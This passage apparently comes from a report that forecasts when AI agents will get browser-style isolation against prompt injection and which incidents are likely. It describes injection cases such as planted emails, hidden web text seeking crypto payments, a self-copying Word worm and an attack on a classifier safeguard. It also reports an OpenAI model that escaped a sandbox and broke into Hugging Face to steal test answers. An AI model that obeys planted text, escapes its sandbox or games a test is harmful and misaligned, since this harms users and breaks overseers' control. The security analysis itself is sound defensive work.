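Stanley and colleagues propose GAAP, a system that asks the user which company or person may receive each piece of private data, stores the answers and blocks all other disclosures, without relying on the model's judgement. It also records what each service has already received, because an airline's confirmation, for example, may contain the passport number the user gave it earlier. GAAP protects only secrecy, so a hostile page could still make the agent buy the wrong thing.

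Together with the designs that blocked most or all attacks in tests, this suggests that enforcement from outside carries over from browsers to agents. Agents need a different rule, though, because their limits have to reflect what the user wants. A browser can compare two origins without that information, but setting an agent's limits requires either asking the user often or letting software guess.

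Browser makers faced a milder form of the problem because they let pages send requests to other sites. Request forgery exploits this exception to isolation, and browsers had no default defence against it for 20 years. Agents need a much wider exception, and flaws there will probably take the longest to fix.

### Old pages and young agents

Mozilla gave up its cookie default because the default broke too many websites. Agents are only a few years old, and a company that runs one can often change every copy at once. When OpenAI found a new class of prompt injection in its own tests in late 2025, it retrained the model behind Atlas's agent and sent the new version to all users.

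Netscape's quick fix in 1996 is another reason not to expect decades of delay. JavaScript was so new that few pages can have depended on reading data from other servers. If agents are at a similar stage, their makers can still adopt strict defaults without breaking much existing software.

That stage may already be ending. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, came out in November 2025. By May 2026, more than 360,000 people had starred it on GitHub, and marketplaces offered over a million skills, add-ons that describe how an agent can do something new. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) also reports more than 100 published vulnerabilities, 46 of them high or critical.

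Skills could make restrictions hard to add later, as old web pages did for browsers. A skill describes how to reach a goal, and the model chooses the tools when it runs, so the same skill can lead to different actions each time. Nobody could list in advance which skills a new restriction would break. People also run OpenClaw on their own machines, so no company can switch on a new default for everyone.

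Commercial pressure also discourages compulsory approvals. Stanley and colleagues list Amazon, Google and Apple among the companies building assistants that work across a user's accounts. Such products compete on how much they can do without help, and Anthropic's extension already has a mode that skips approvals. People used to that mode would see having to approve actions as a step backwards.

SQL injection has an exact fix, but it still caused a decade of breaches before defaults improved. According to David C, researchers described it in the 1990s and attacks peaked around 2010. By then, many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. He fears the same pattern for prompt injection, as companies put language models into most of their applications.

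The objection is still fairly strong for agents that one company controls, such as Atlas or Copilot. Once such a company has a working design, it should be able to make that design the default faster than browser makers could, but it may choose not to. Anthropic left code that accepted forged clicks in place for weeks, even though it didn't need that code to keep old web pages working.

### Searching for flaws at machine speed

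For most of the browser's history, people found its flaws slowly, with some help from automated testing. In February 2026, however, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, which Anthropic says is almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as Mozilla fixed in all of 2025. A stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, then found 271 more, 180 of them high severity. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. One flaw that Mozilla found with AI was 20 years old.

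Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports a similar experience with Chrome, with 1,072 security fixes in versions 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. The AI that Google used to look for flaws also found one that had survived for over 13 years and could have let a compromised page process read files on the user's computer. By the end of July, Google had fixed more than 1,800 flaws that year, according to SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace*.

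Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, concluded in the spring that such defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all" (quoted in The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*). But defenders were still finding them in large numbers months later. In late October, Arghire (2026), in *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, counted 167 security patches in a single Firefox release. In November, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported another large batch, and Arntz (2026), in *Chrome patches six critical flaws, two found with AI's help*, reported 204 fixes in Chrome 158. Holley may still be right, but developers keep adding code, so the total will fall only if they add flaws more slowly than defenders remove them.

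Attackers can use the same tools. When a browser maker patches open-source code, the patch becomes public before most users receive it and shows where the flaw was. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Mythos Preview 18 such patches to Firefox's JavaScript engine. It produced eight working exploits, the first in under an hour, while the median wait for the patched version was 19 days. The test used only the engine, so an attack on the whole browser would need more steps.

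Other teams have completed those steps. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reports that the security company XBOW took six days to build an attack that starts in Chrome and ends up running code on Windows. *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026), also from The Hacker News, reports that an unreleased Anthropic model built five complete attacks on major platforms in laboratory tests. The affected companies have patched the flaws in both cases.

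No one has yet detected a comparable wave of attacks by criminals or spies. Kovacs (2026), in *Chrome Update Patches Exploited XML Zero-Day, Eighth This Year*, counted eight Chrome flaws that attackers had used before Google released a fix, as of 10 November. That is few compared with the number of flaws Google repaired.

So far, the searches seem to have helped browser makers most, because they can search their code before release and fix what they find. Google is testing two security releases a week and developing a way to update most of Chrome without a restart. People who get fixes late are worse off than before, including users of the agentic browsers that lag behind on Chromium's patches.

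Defenders against prompt injection have no finite list of flaws to fix. OpenAI trained a model to attack the agent in its Atlas browser, and let the model see the agent's private reasoning, which outside attackers can't see. In one attack the model found, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but a planted email misled it into sending her boss a resignation letter instead. OpenAI trains the agent to resist the attacks found this way, which is a fast defence but only makes them less likely to succeed. Using AI to search for flaws should bring more lasting improvements in the ordinary code around the model, where an engineer can fix a fault such as failing to check who sent a message.

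Finding vulnerabilities faster would not have saved much time on the slowest browser defences. Request forgery was publicly known long before browser makers acted, and the risk of breaking websites delayed the default defence. AI may shorten engineering projects as large as site isolation, since Google expects AI to speed up security work that would once have taken years. Persuading thousands of website owners to accept a change will probably remain slow.

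### Operating systems as a rival comparison

Pirch and colleagues compare agents to operating systems instead. In their comparison, the model is an untrusted user, the software around it is the kernel (the core of the system, which controls access to everything else), its tools are requests to the kernel, and its context is memory. The four open-source agents they tested broke basic rules for operating systems. All four put trusted and untrusted text in one context and checked access to files at the same privilege level they used to process input. Pirch and colleagues conclude that established techniques could fix many of the weaknesses, but that some of the agents' abilities are insecure by design.

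The comparison with operating systems suits agents such as OpenClaw, which work with files and programs as well as web pages. It also covers the agents that left their test environments in 2026, which have no counterpart in the browser record. It is less useful for the most common incidents in consumer products, where a stranger's text reaches an agent that holds the user's logins. Browsers have handled strangers' content alongside users' logins since the 1990s, whereas Hardy's operating system enforced its own rule correctly and still lost the bills.

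A comparison with operating systems would not support a more hopeful forecast either. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* likens prompt injection to buffer overflows, which took decades to contain through layered defences and a move to programming languages that prevent them. That move is unfinished, as most of Chrome's code is still in C++, which allows buffer overflows.

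### Duration and types of incident

The shared channel and the confused deputy are the best premises for predicting what will go wrong with agents. They suggest that, whichever company makes the product, strangers' text will keep steering agents and other programs will keep giving agents orders in the user's name. The objections to these premises strengthen that prediction because they make a complete fix less likely. Neither premise can be used to predict when a fix will come, because a flaw can be correctly understood long before it is fixed, as happened with request forgery.

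Estimates of duration depend on the other three premises, and the objections to those premises suggest both longer and shorter times. Agents need limits that reflect the user's wishes, so a default could take longer to design than it did for browsers. Central updates and AI-assisted engineering could make it faster to build and deliver, but the longer companies wait, the more connectors, skills and users' habits will reduce that advantage. Browser history is therefore a better guide to the kinds of incident to expect with agents than to how long agents will take.

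OpenAI's comparison with scams better fits incidents that the browser comparison doesn't cover, such as the BioShocking game. Limiting what an agent can reach would reduce the damage from such tricks, but the browser record is no basis for predicting when the tricks might stop working.

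## Forecast of how long agent isolation will take and which incidents will drive it

Seven dated cases from the browser record provide a starting point for estimating when agents will get strong isolation. Forecasters call such a set of past cases a reference class. They start with how long the past cases took, then adjust for what is different about the new one.

### Forecasting from similar cases

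People who plan from the details of their own project tend to leave out delays they don't expect. An engineer asked in 2016 when Chrome would make same-site cookies the default would have thought about code and broken websites, but would not have allowed several months for a pandemic. The durations of past projects include such delays, whatever caused them.

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested a related method. Experts listed past situations, rated how similar each was to the one they had to predict, and matched its outcome to a possible outcome of the new situation. An administrator then derived the forecast from these lists. Across eight conflict situations, experts predicted the decision correctly 32% of the time without the method, little better than chance, and 46% of the time with it. Accuracy rose to 60% among experts who could think of at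 least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Working together didn't make experts' forecasts more accurate.

This modestly supports forecasting from browser history. Even the best group was wrong two times in five, and the experts were predicting which decision people would make, not how many years something would take.

The result for experts with two or more analogies is also a reason to look beyond browsers. SQL injection and buffer overflows stayed dangerous for a decade or longer, so long delays aren't unique to browsers. But all three cases involve software that many people already depended on, and all three would make the forecast too long if agents turn out to be easier to change.

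### Willison's predictions

Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, has been forecasting its consequences for years. In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* (Willison, 2026), he admits that every six months he predicts a headline-grabbing attack and it doesn't happen. Three days earlier, in *Oxide and Friends Predictions 2026, today at 4pm PT* (Willison, 2026), he wrote that his predictions from the previous January did "very badly".

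Willison's prediction for 2026 was a "Challenger disaster" for coding agents, named after the space shuttle lost in 1986. He took the argument from an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger about how people get used to working unsafely because nothing bad has happened to them yet. Willison said he was one of the people who give coding agents almost unlimited access to their computers.

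This argument is hard to test because each quiet year should make people more careless, so a failed prediction hardly counts against it. Even if the argument is right, it is useless for choosing a date.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In March, Willison (2026) described how an outsider could compromise official releases of Cline, a coding assistant, by sending text to an AI helper that sorted bug reports. In June, Willison (2026) described a challenge in which about 2,000 people sent 6,000 emails to an OpenClaw agent, trying to make it reveal a secret, and all failed. He took this as a sign that training had made the attacks much harder, though he still wouldn't trust an agent where one successful attack could do irreversible damage. On 8 August he repeated the Challenger prediction and said he would dearly like to be proved wrong by the end of the year.

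Whether any event of 2026 qualifies depends partly on the definition. In July, an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). The incident certainly made headlines, but OpenAI had turned the model's guardrails off for the test, and no attacker's text was involved.

Willison also predicted in January that 2026 would be the year "we're going to solve sandboxing". A sandbox limits what a program can reach, and he wanted to run other people's code without risking his files. He thought the technology existed and mainly needed to become easier to use.

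That prediction looks wrong, or at least early. The OpenAI model had to break out of a sandbox before it reached Hugging Face. Willison (2026) reports that researchers at Parameter Labs took over ChatGPT accounts through a flaw in the sandboxed frame that displays interactive pages. He was also still working on the problem himself, introducing three programs that run an agent's code inside a sandbox while the agent stays outside it (Willison, 2026). Better tools exist, but users don't get them by default.

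Anthropic chose a different default for its coding agent, Claude Code. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on most plans have used "auto mode", in which a classifier selects which actions to block, so the user doesn't have to approve each one. Anthropic supported the decision with a study of 1,053 paid testers who each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary approval requests. Only 13.6% of them refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of the commands. In a separate evaluation by Trajectory Labs, all 720 prompt injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode failed.

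Within three weeks, Rehberger had found an attack that he said worked 80% of the time, and Willison wrote it up. In a few runs, Claude detected the hostile code running and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked its command. A reader pointed out that the attack wasn't strictly prompt injection, because the model never followed hostile instructions, and Willison agreed.

Auto mode may well be safer than a tired person clicking "OK". But it is a probabilistic defence, and a good one can delay the adoption of structural defences as the default by making them seem less urgent.

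### Surveys and prediction markets

In spring 2025, Matthew Jagielski of Google DeepMind asked 22 researchers at a machine-learning conference for the worst outcome of prompt injection they expected that year (*ICLR 2025 Prompt Injection Poll*, Jagielski, 2025). Some gave more than one answer. Twelve named malicious code written by a hijacked coding agent, 11 named stolen data, five named widespread influence on people's opinions and purchases, and three named direct financial losses. Several thought prompt injection wouldn't be very bad in 2025, mainly because attackers had easier methods or because people wouldn't yet trust agents with much.

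The researchers named the right kinds of problem. EchoLeak and the attacks on Comet were ways to steal data, and the "Summarize with AI" buttons are a commercial form of influence. One participant, Yiming Zhang, guessed that damages would stay under $10 million through the end of 2025. Nobody has published a total to check this against, but the best-known cases that year were demonstrations, which fits his guess. Only one participant mentioned defences, and Jagielski took this to mean that the others didn't expect a complete solution to be in place that year.

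Questions on forecasting platforms have mostly covered neighbouring subjects:

- Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) asked about systems outside an AI's designated environment. The median of 14 forecasters was July 2028, with about a one-in-four chance of anything before 30 January 2027. On a plain reading of the question, the break-in at Hugging Face came two years before that median.
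- dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), in *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, asked whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The 84 forecasters gave it about 1%, and it didn't happen.
- *Computer-use AI agent gets scammed / falls victim to a phishing attack* (2025), a play-money market, stood at 86% for such a case in 2025. The rules required lost money or surrendered login details, but one trader still had to ask how far the scam needed to go.

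This record of forecasts is small and messy, and only 14 people answered one of the questions. Even so, people predicted the kind of failure better than its timing. Willison expected a public disaster too early, and the Metaculus forecasters expected a break-in by an AI too late.

### The browser intervals applied to agents

The calculation starts with the time each class of browser bypass took to get a default defence. Three classes still have no default defence, so their times so far are minimums. The time until the first browser defence approximates engineering time, and the time from then until the default approximates adoption time. The last two columns show the effect of faster engineering by cutting engineering time to a half or a quarter and leaving adoption time unchanged.

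All figures are in years, and a plus sign marks a minimum.

| Class | Until first defence | From then to default | Total | Engineering halved | Engineering quartered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts reading other servers' pages | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Clickjacking | 0.3 | 17.9+ | 18.2+ | 18.1+ | 18.0+ |
| Cross-site request forgery | 16.0 | 4.3 | 20.3 | 12.3 | 8.3 |
| Client-side cross-site scripting | 14.8 | 6.6+ | 21.4+ | 14.0+ | 10.3+ |
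| History sniffing | 8.0 | 15.2 | 23.2 | 19.2 | 17.2 |
| Cross-site scripting | 3.0 | 23.8+ | 26.8+ | 25.3+ | 24.6+ |
| DNS rebinding | 1.0 | 28.0 | 29.0 | 28.5 | 28.3 |
| Median | | | at least 21.4 | at least 18.1 | at least 17.2 |

For agents, the count starts in September 2022, when prompt injection got its name. Counting from indirect prompt injection in February 2023 would move every date five months later.

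| Assumption | Median | Date for agents | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser pace | At least 21 years | 2044 or later | 2023 to 2051 or later |
| Engineering takes half as long | At least 18 years | Late 2040 or later | 2022 or 2023 to 2051 or later |
| Engineering takes a quarter as long | At least 17 years | End of 2039 or later | 2022 to about 2051 or later |

Agents have already gone without isolation for longer than the quickest browser case did, so the early end of each range is no longer possible. Excluding that case raises the unadjusted median to at least 22 years.

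Cutting engineering time to a quarter brings the median forward by only about four years, because most of the delay in the browser record came after somebody had shipped a first defence. Even that may overstate the effect, because the calculation counts the 16 years before the first defence against request forgery as engineering time. Browser makers spent most of those years leaving the problem to websites, and faster programming might not have changed that.

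The Kaplan–Meier estimate, a standard statistical method for handling unfinished cases, gives medians of 23, 19 and 28 years under the three assumptions. The last figure must be wrong, because quicker engineering can't lengthen the wait. There are only seven cases, three of them unfinished, so moving one case in the order can shift the median by a decade. The simple minimums above are cruder but more stable.

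Adoption time matters far more than engineering time. If engineering took a quarter as long and adoption half as long, the median would fall to at least nine years, which puts it in late 2031 or later. The forecast depends mostly on whether agent makers can change their defaults faster than browser makers could.

### If AI can replace AI researchers in 2027

The strongest published case for very fast engineering comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on a team of the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar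 work before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an investigation of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration came from AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI has sped up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

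Some of this evidence is hard for outsiders to examine. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), points out that METR called the 80% share a guess. METR also concluded that growth in training compute couldn't explain the acceleration, but its public report omits the supporting details. When METR varied its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, its estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

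The group's forecasts have also moved back and forth. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier models had. A few months later, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought one member's median for a similar milestone forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), two members checked the group's best-known scenario and found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%.

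These swings are a reason to doubt the exact year, but not to dismiss the forecast. Most recently, AI had sped up research more than the group's models predicted. A forecast of agent isolation should account for that, so it is reasonable, and possibly cautious, to assume that engineering time will fall to a quarter.

AI that good could also speed up adoption by testing a strict default against thousands of connectors and repairing the ones that break, which is work that browser makers had to leave to website owners. But it could not make users welcome more approval requests or make a company give up a convenient feature. Attackers would have similar help, so as many attacks could still happen even if adoption took fewer years.

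### Probabilities for a default defence

The probabilities in the rest of this section are this reference's own estimates of how likely it is that products used by more than half of the people who give agents access to their logins will have a structural defence on by default. A defence counts as structural if code outside the model limits where an agent that has read a stranger's content can send data, and which actions it can take in the user's accounts. It doesn't count if a model that has been exposed to the stranger's content sets those limits.

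Chrome's origin sets don't pass this test yet, because a model that reads web content helps choose the origins. Someone with a looser definition could argue that the date has already arrived.

The estimate combines two scenarios. The slow one assumes that agents follow the browser record, except that engineering takes a quarter as long. Six classes of browser failure lasted longer than agents have been around. Even with the faster engineering, none of the six would have had a default protection in the time agents will have had by the end of 2028. Request forgery would have had one by the equivalent of 2031, but the other five would still have had none by the equivalent of 2036.

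In the fast scenario, a few companies build the defence into products they control, as Google did over five years with site isolation. Google published its design for Chrome's agent in December 2025. Five years from then is December 2030, and half that time is mid-2028. The percentages for this scenario are a judgement based on those two dates, with an allowance for companies that hesitate to turn on a finished defence.

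| By the end of | Slow scenario (weight one third) | Fast scenario (weight two thirds) | Combined, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 0% | 30% | 20% |
| 2031 | 17% | 70% | 50% |
| 2036 | 17% | 90% | 65% |

The fast scenario gets more weight because agent makers can update their products centrally and already have designs that worked in tests. At least one narrow structural defence is also on by default for ordinary users. Anthropic lets Claude's chat assistant open only web addresses that the user typed or that its own search tool returned, so a hostile page can't simply get it to add private data to an attacker's address and open it. In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul had found an exception to this rule through which an attacker could obtain a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic fixed this by removing the exception, which is how healthy browser defences develop,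 and the process took far less than 20 years.

The weights are still the least certain part of the estimate. Reversing them would give 10%, 34% and 41%. Even the combined estimate leaves about a one-in-three chance that the most used agents will have no such default at the end of 2036, 14 years after prompt injection got its name.

### Incidents likely by the end of 2028

Incidents are easier to forecast than defences, because researchers have already demonstrated every type in the table and people have begun trying some of them on real users. The tests exclude demonstrations and count only cases first reported after 5 December 2026. One attack could satisfy several tests, so the probabilities shouldn't be added together.

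| Incident | Probability by the end of 2028 | Test | Browser precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks through helpers and extensions | 80% | A vendor or public authority confirms that an extension, connector or similar add-on took data through an agent from at least 1,000 users | Over-powerful extensions and plug-ins |
| Misused logins | 75% | A vendor or public authority confirms that a stranger's text made agents act in users' accounts, with at least 100 victims or $1 million lost | Cross-site request forgery and cross-site scripting |
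| Careless approvals | 60% | A published investigation finds that a user, or an agent acting for one, approved an attacker's request and that at least $1 million was lost | Clickjacking |
| Poisoned memory | 45% | A vendor confirms that text saved in one session caused unauthorised actions in later ones for at least 100 users | Cross-site scripting that a site stores |
| Self-spreading content | 35% | Text copies itself from one user's agent to another's outside a test and reaches at least 1,000 users | Samy's worm on MySpace |

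Leaks through helpers come first because they require the least from an attacker. ClaudeBleed and BragJack worked through ordinary extensions, and neither needed text that could fool a well-trained model. Companies that agents deal with can cause leaks too. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, December 2026) reported that Alibaba Cloud had been sending AI agents prompts asking for local data and the agents' operating instructions. The company had deliberately used these prompts in production. It described them as a measure against abuse and said it would stop.

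Criminals are becoming more interested in misusing logins. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. Tools like these let people carry out attacks they couldn't have invented themselves.

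The estimate for misused logins would be higher if models weren't improving. The 6,000 failed emails suggest that simple attacks on a well-trained model now rarely work. But Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks may be mostly one attack repeated. The number of attacks a maker has found and trained against may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent will handle a new one. Another reason the estimate isn't closer to certainty is that a victim may never learn that an agent caused a loss, and a vendor may not want to disclose it.

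About 86% of Anthropic's testers let the dangerous command through, so careless approvals are common if those testers are typical. The testers were being paid to test software and may have had little to lose, so people might take more care with their own bank accounts. But real users see far more requests than the testers did. The main doubt is again whether an investigation will have the evidence to establish that an approval was the step that failed.

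The test for poisoned memory does not count biased advice. If it did, the "Summarize with AI" buttons would probably have met it already. Most thieves will have quicker options than stealing through memory, which requires them to plant the text, wait for a later session and hope that the agent then has something worth taking.

Self-spreading content is the least likely of the five but could reach the most people. In July 2026, Willison described work by Håkon Måløy on Microsoft's Copilot for Word. Hidden text in one document could make Copilot alter a new document and copy the hidden text into it, and the new document could then spread the attack. Microsoft had 144 days to respond before publication, but no fix yet covered the whole class of attacks.

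Samy's worm appeared five years and eight months after cross-site scripting was publicly described. The same interval from September 2022 ends in May 2028. One worm is weak evidence for the timing, and it depended on a single site where a million people could view each other's profiles. A worm carried in Office documents would spread more slowly, and Microsoft could block a known text centrally. Agents that read and answer each other's messages would spread a worm more easily, and the growth of such agents is the main reason the estimate is as high as 35%.

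The most likely incidents may not be the ones that speed up isolation. A company can usually fix a leak through an extension with an ordinary remedy, such as checking who sent an instruction, without changing what its agent may do with a stranger's text. A widely reported theft through misused logins would put more direct pressure on companies to change that, because the customer would blame the agent's maker and no single patch would resolve the complaint.

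Pressure alone may still achieve little. Samy's worm didn't lead to a default defence, but Spectre did because Google had one nearly ready. An incident will speed up agent isolation most if a company already has a working design that it has been reluctant to turn on. Several teams have built prototypes and Google has shipped part of one, so a company is more likely to be in that position in 2028 than in 2027.

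### Events that would move the forecast

The largest single change to the estimate could come from Chrome. If Google gave its agent separate sets for reading and writing, and filled them according to a fixed rule or the user's choice, the estimate for the end of 2028 would rise from 20% to about 40%. Google has already designed the separate sets, and other browser makers have often followed Chrome.

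A large, confirmed theft through hijacked agents in 2027 would raise the 2031 estimate from 50% to about 60%. A self-spreading attack would raise it slightly more, because companies would have to act while it was still spreading. If AI able to replace the best researchers arrived in 2027, the 2031 estimate would also rise to about 60%. It would go higher only if companies used that AI to make strict defaults compatible with existing connectors and skills.

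Better models could delay isolation. If independent testers confirmed over a year or more that the leading agents resist almost all attacks, including new ones, makers would have less reason to accept the inconvenience of a structural limit. The 2031 estimate would then fall to about 40%, although users would also suffer fewer attacks. More products with a default like Claude Code's auto mode would have a similar effect, as would rapid growth in connectors that a later restriction might break.

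If, by the end of 2027, no major maker is testing a structural limit on what its agent can do in logged-in accounts, the estimate for the end of 2028 should drop to about 5%. Such a limit needs months of trials before it can become the default for most users, as Chrome's cookie change did.
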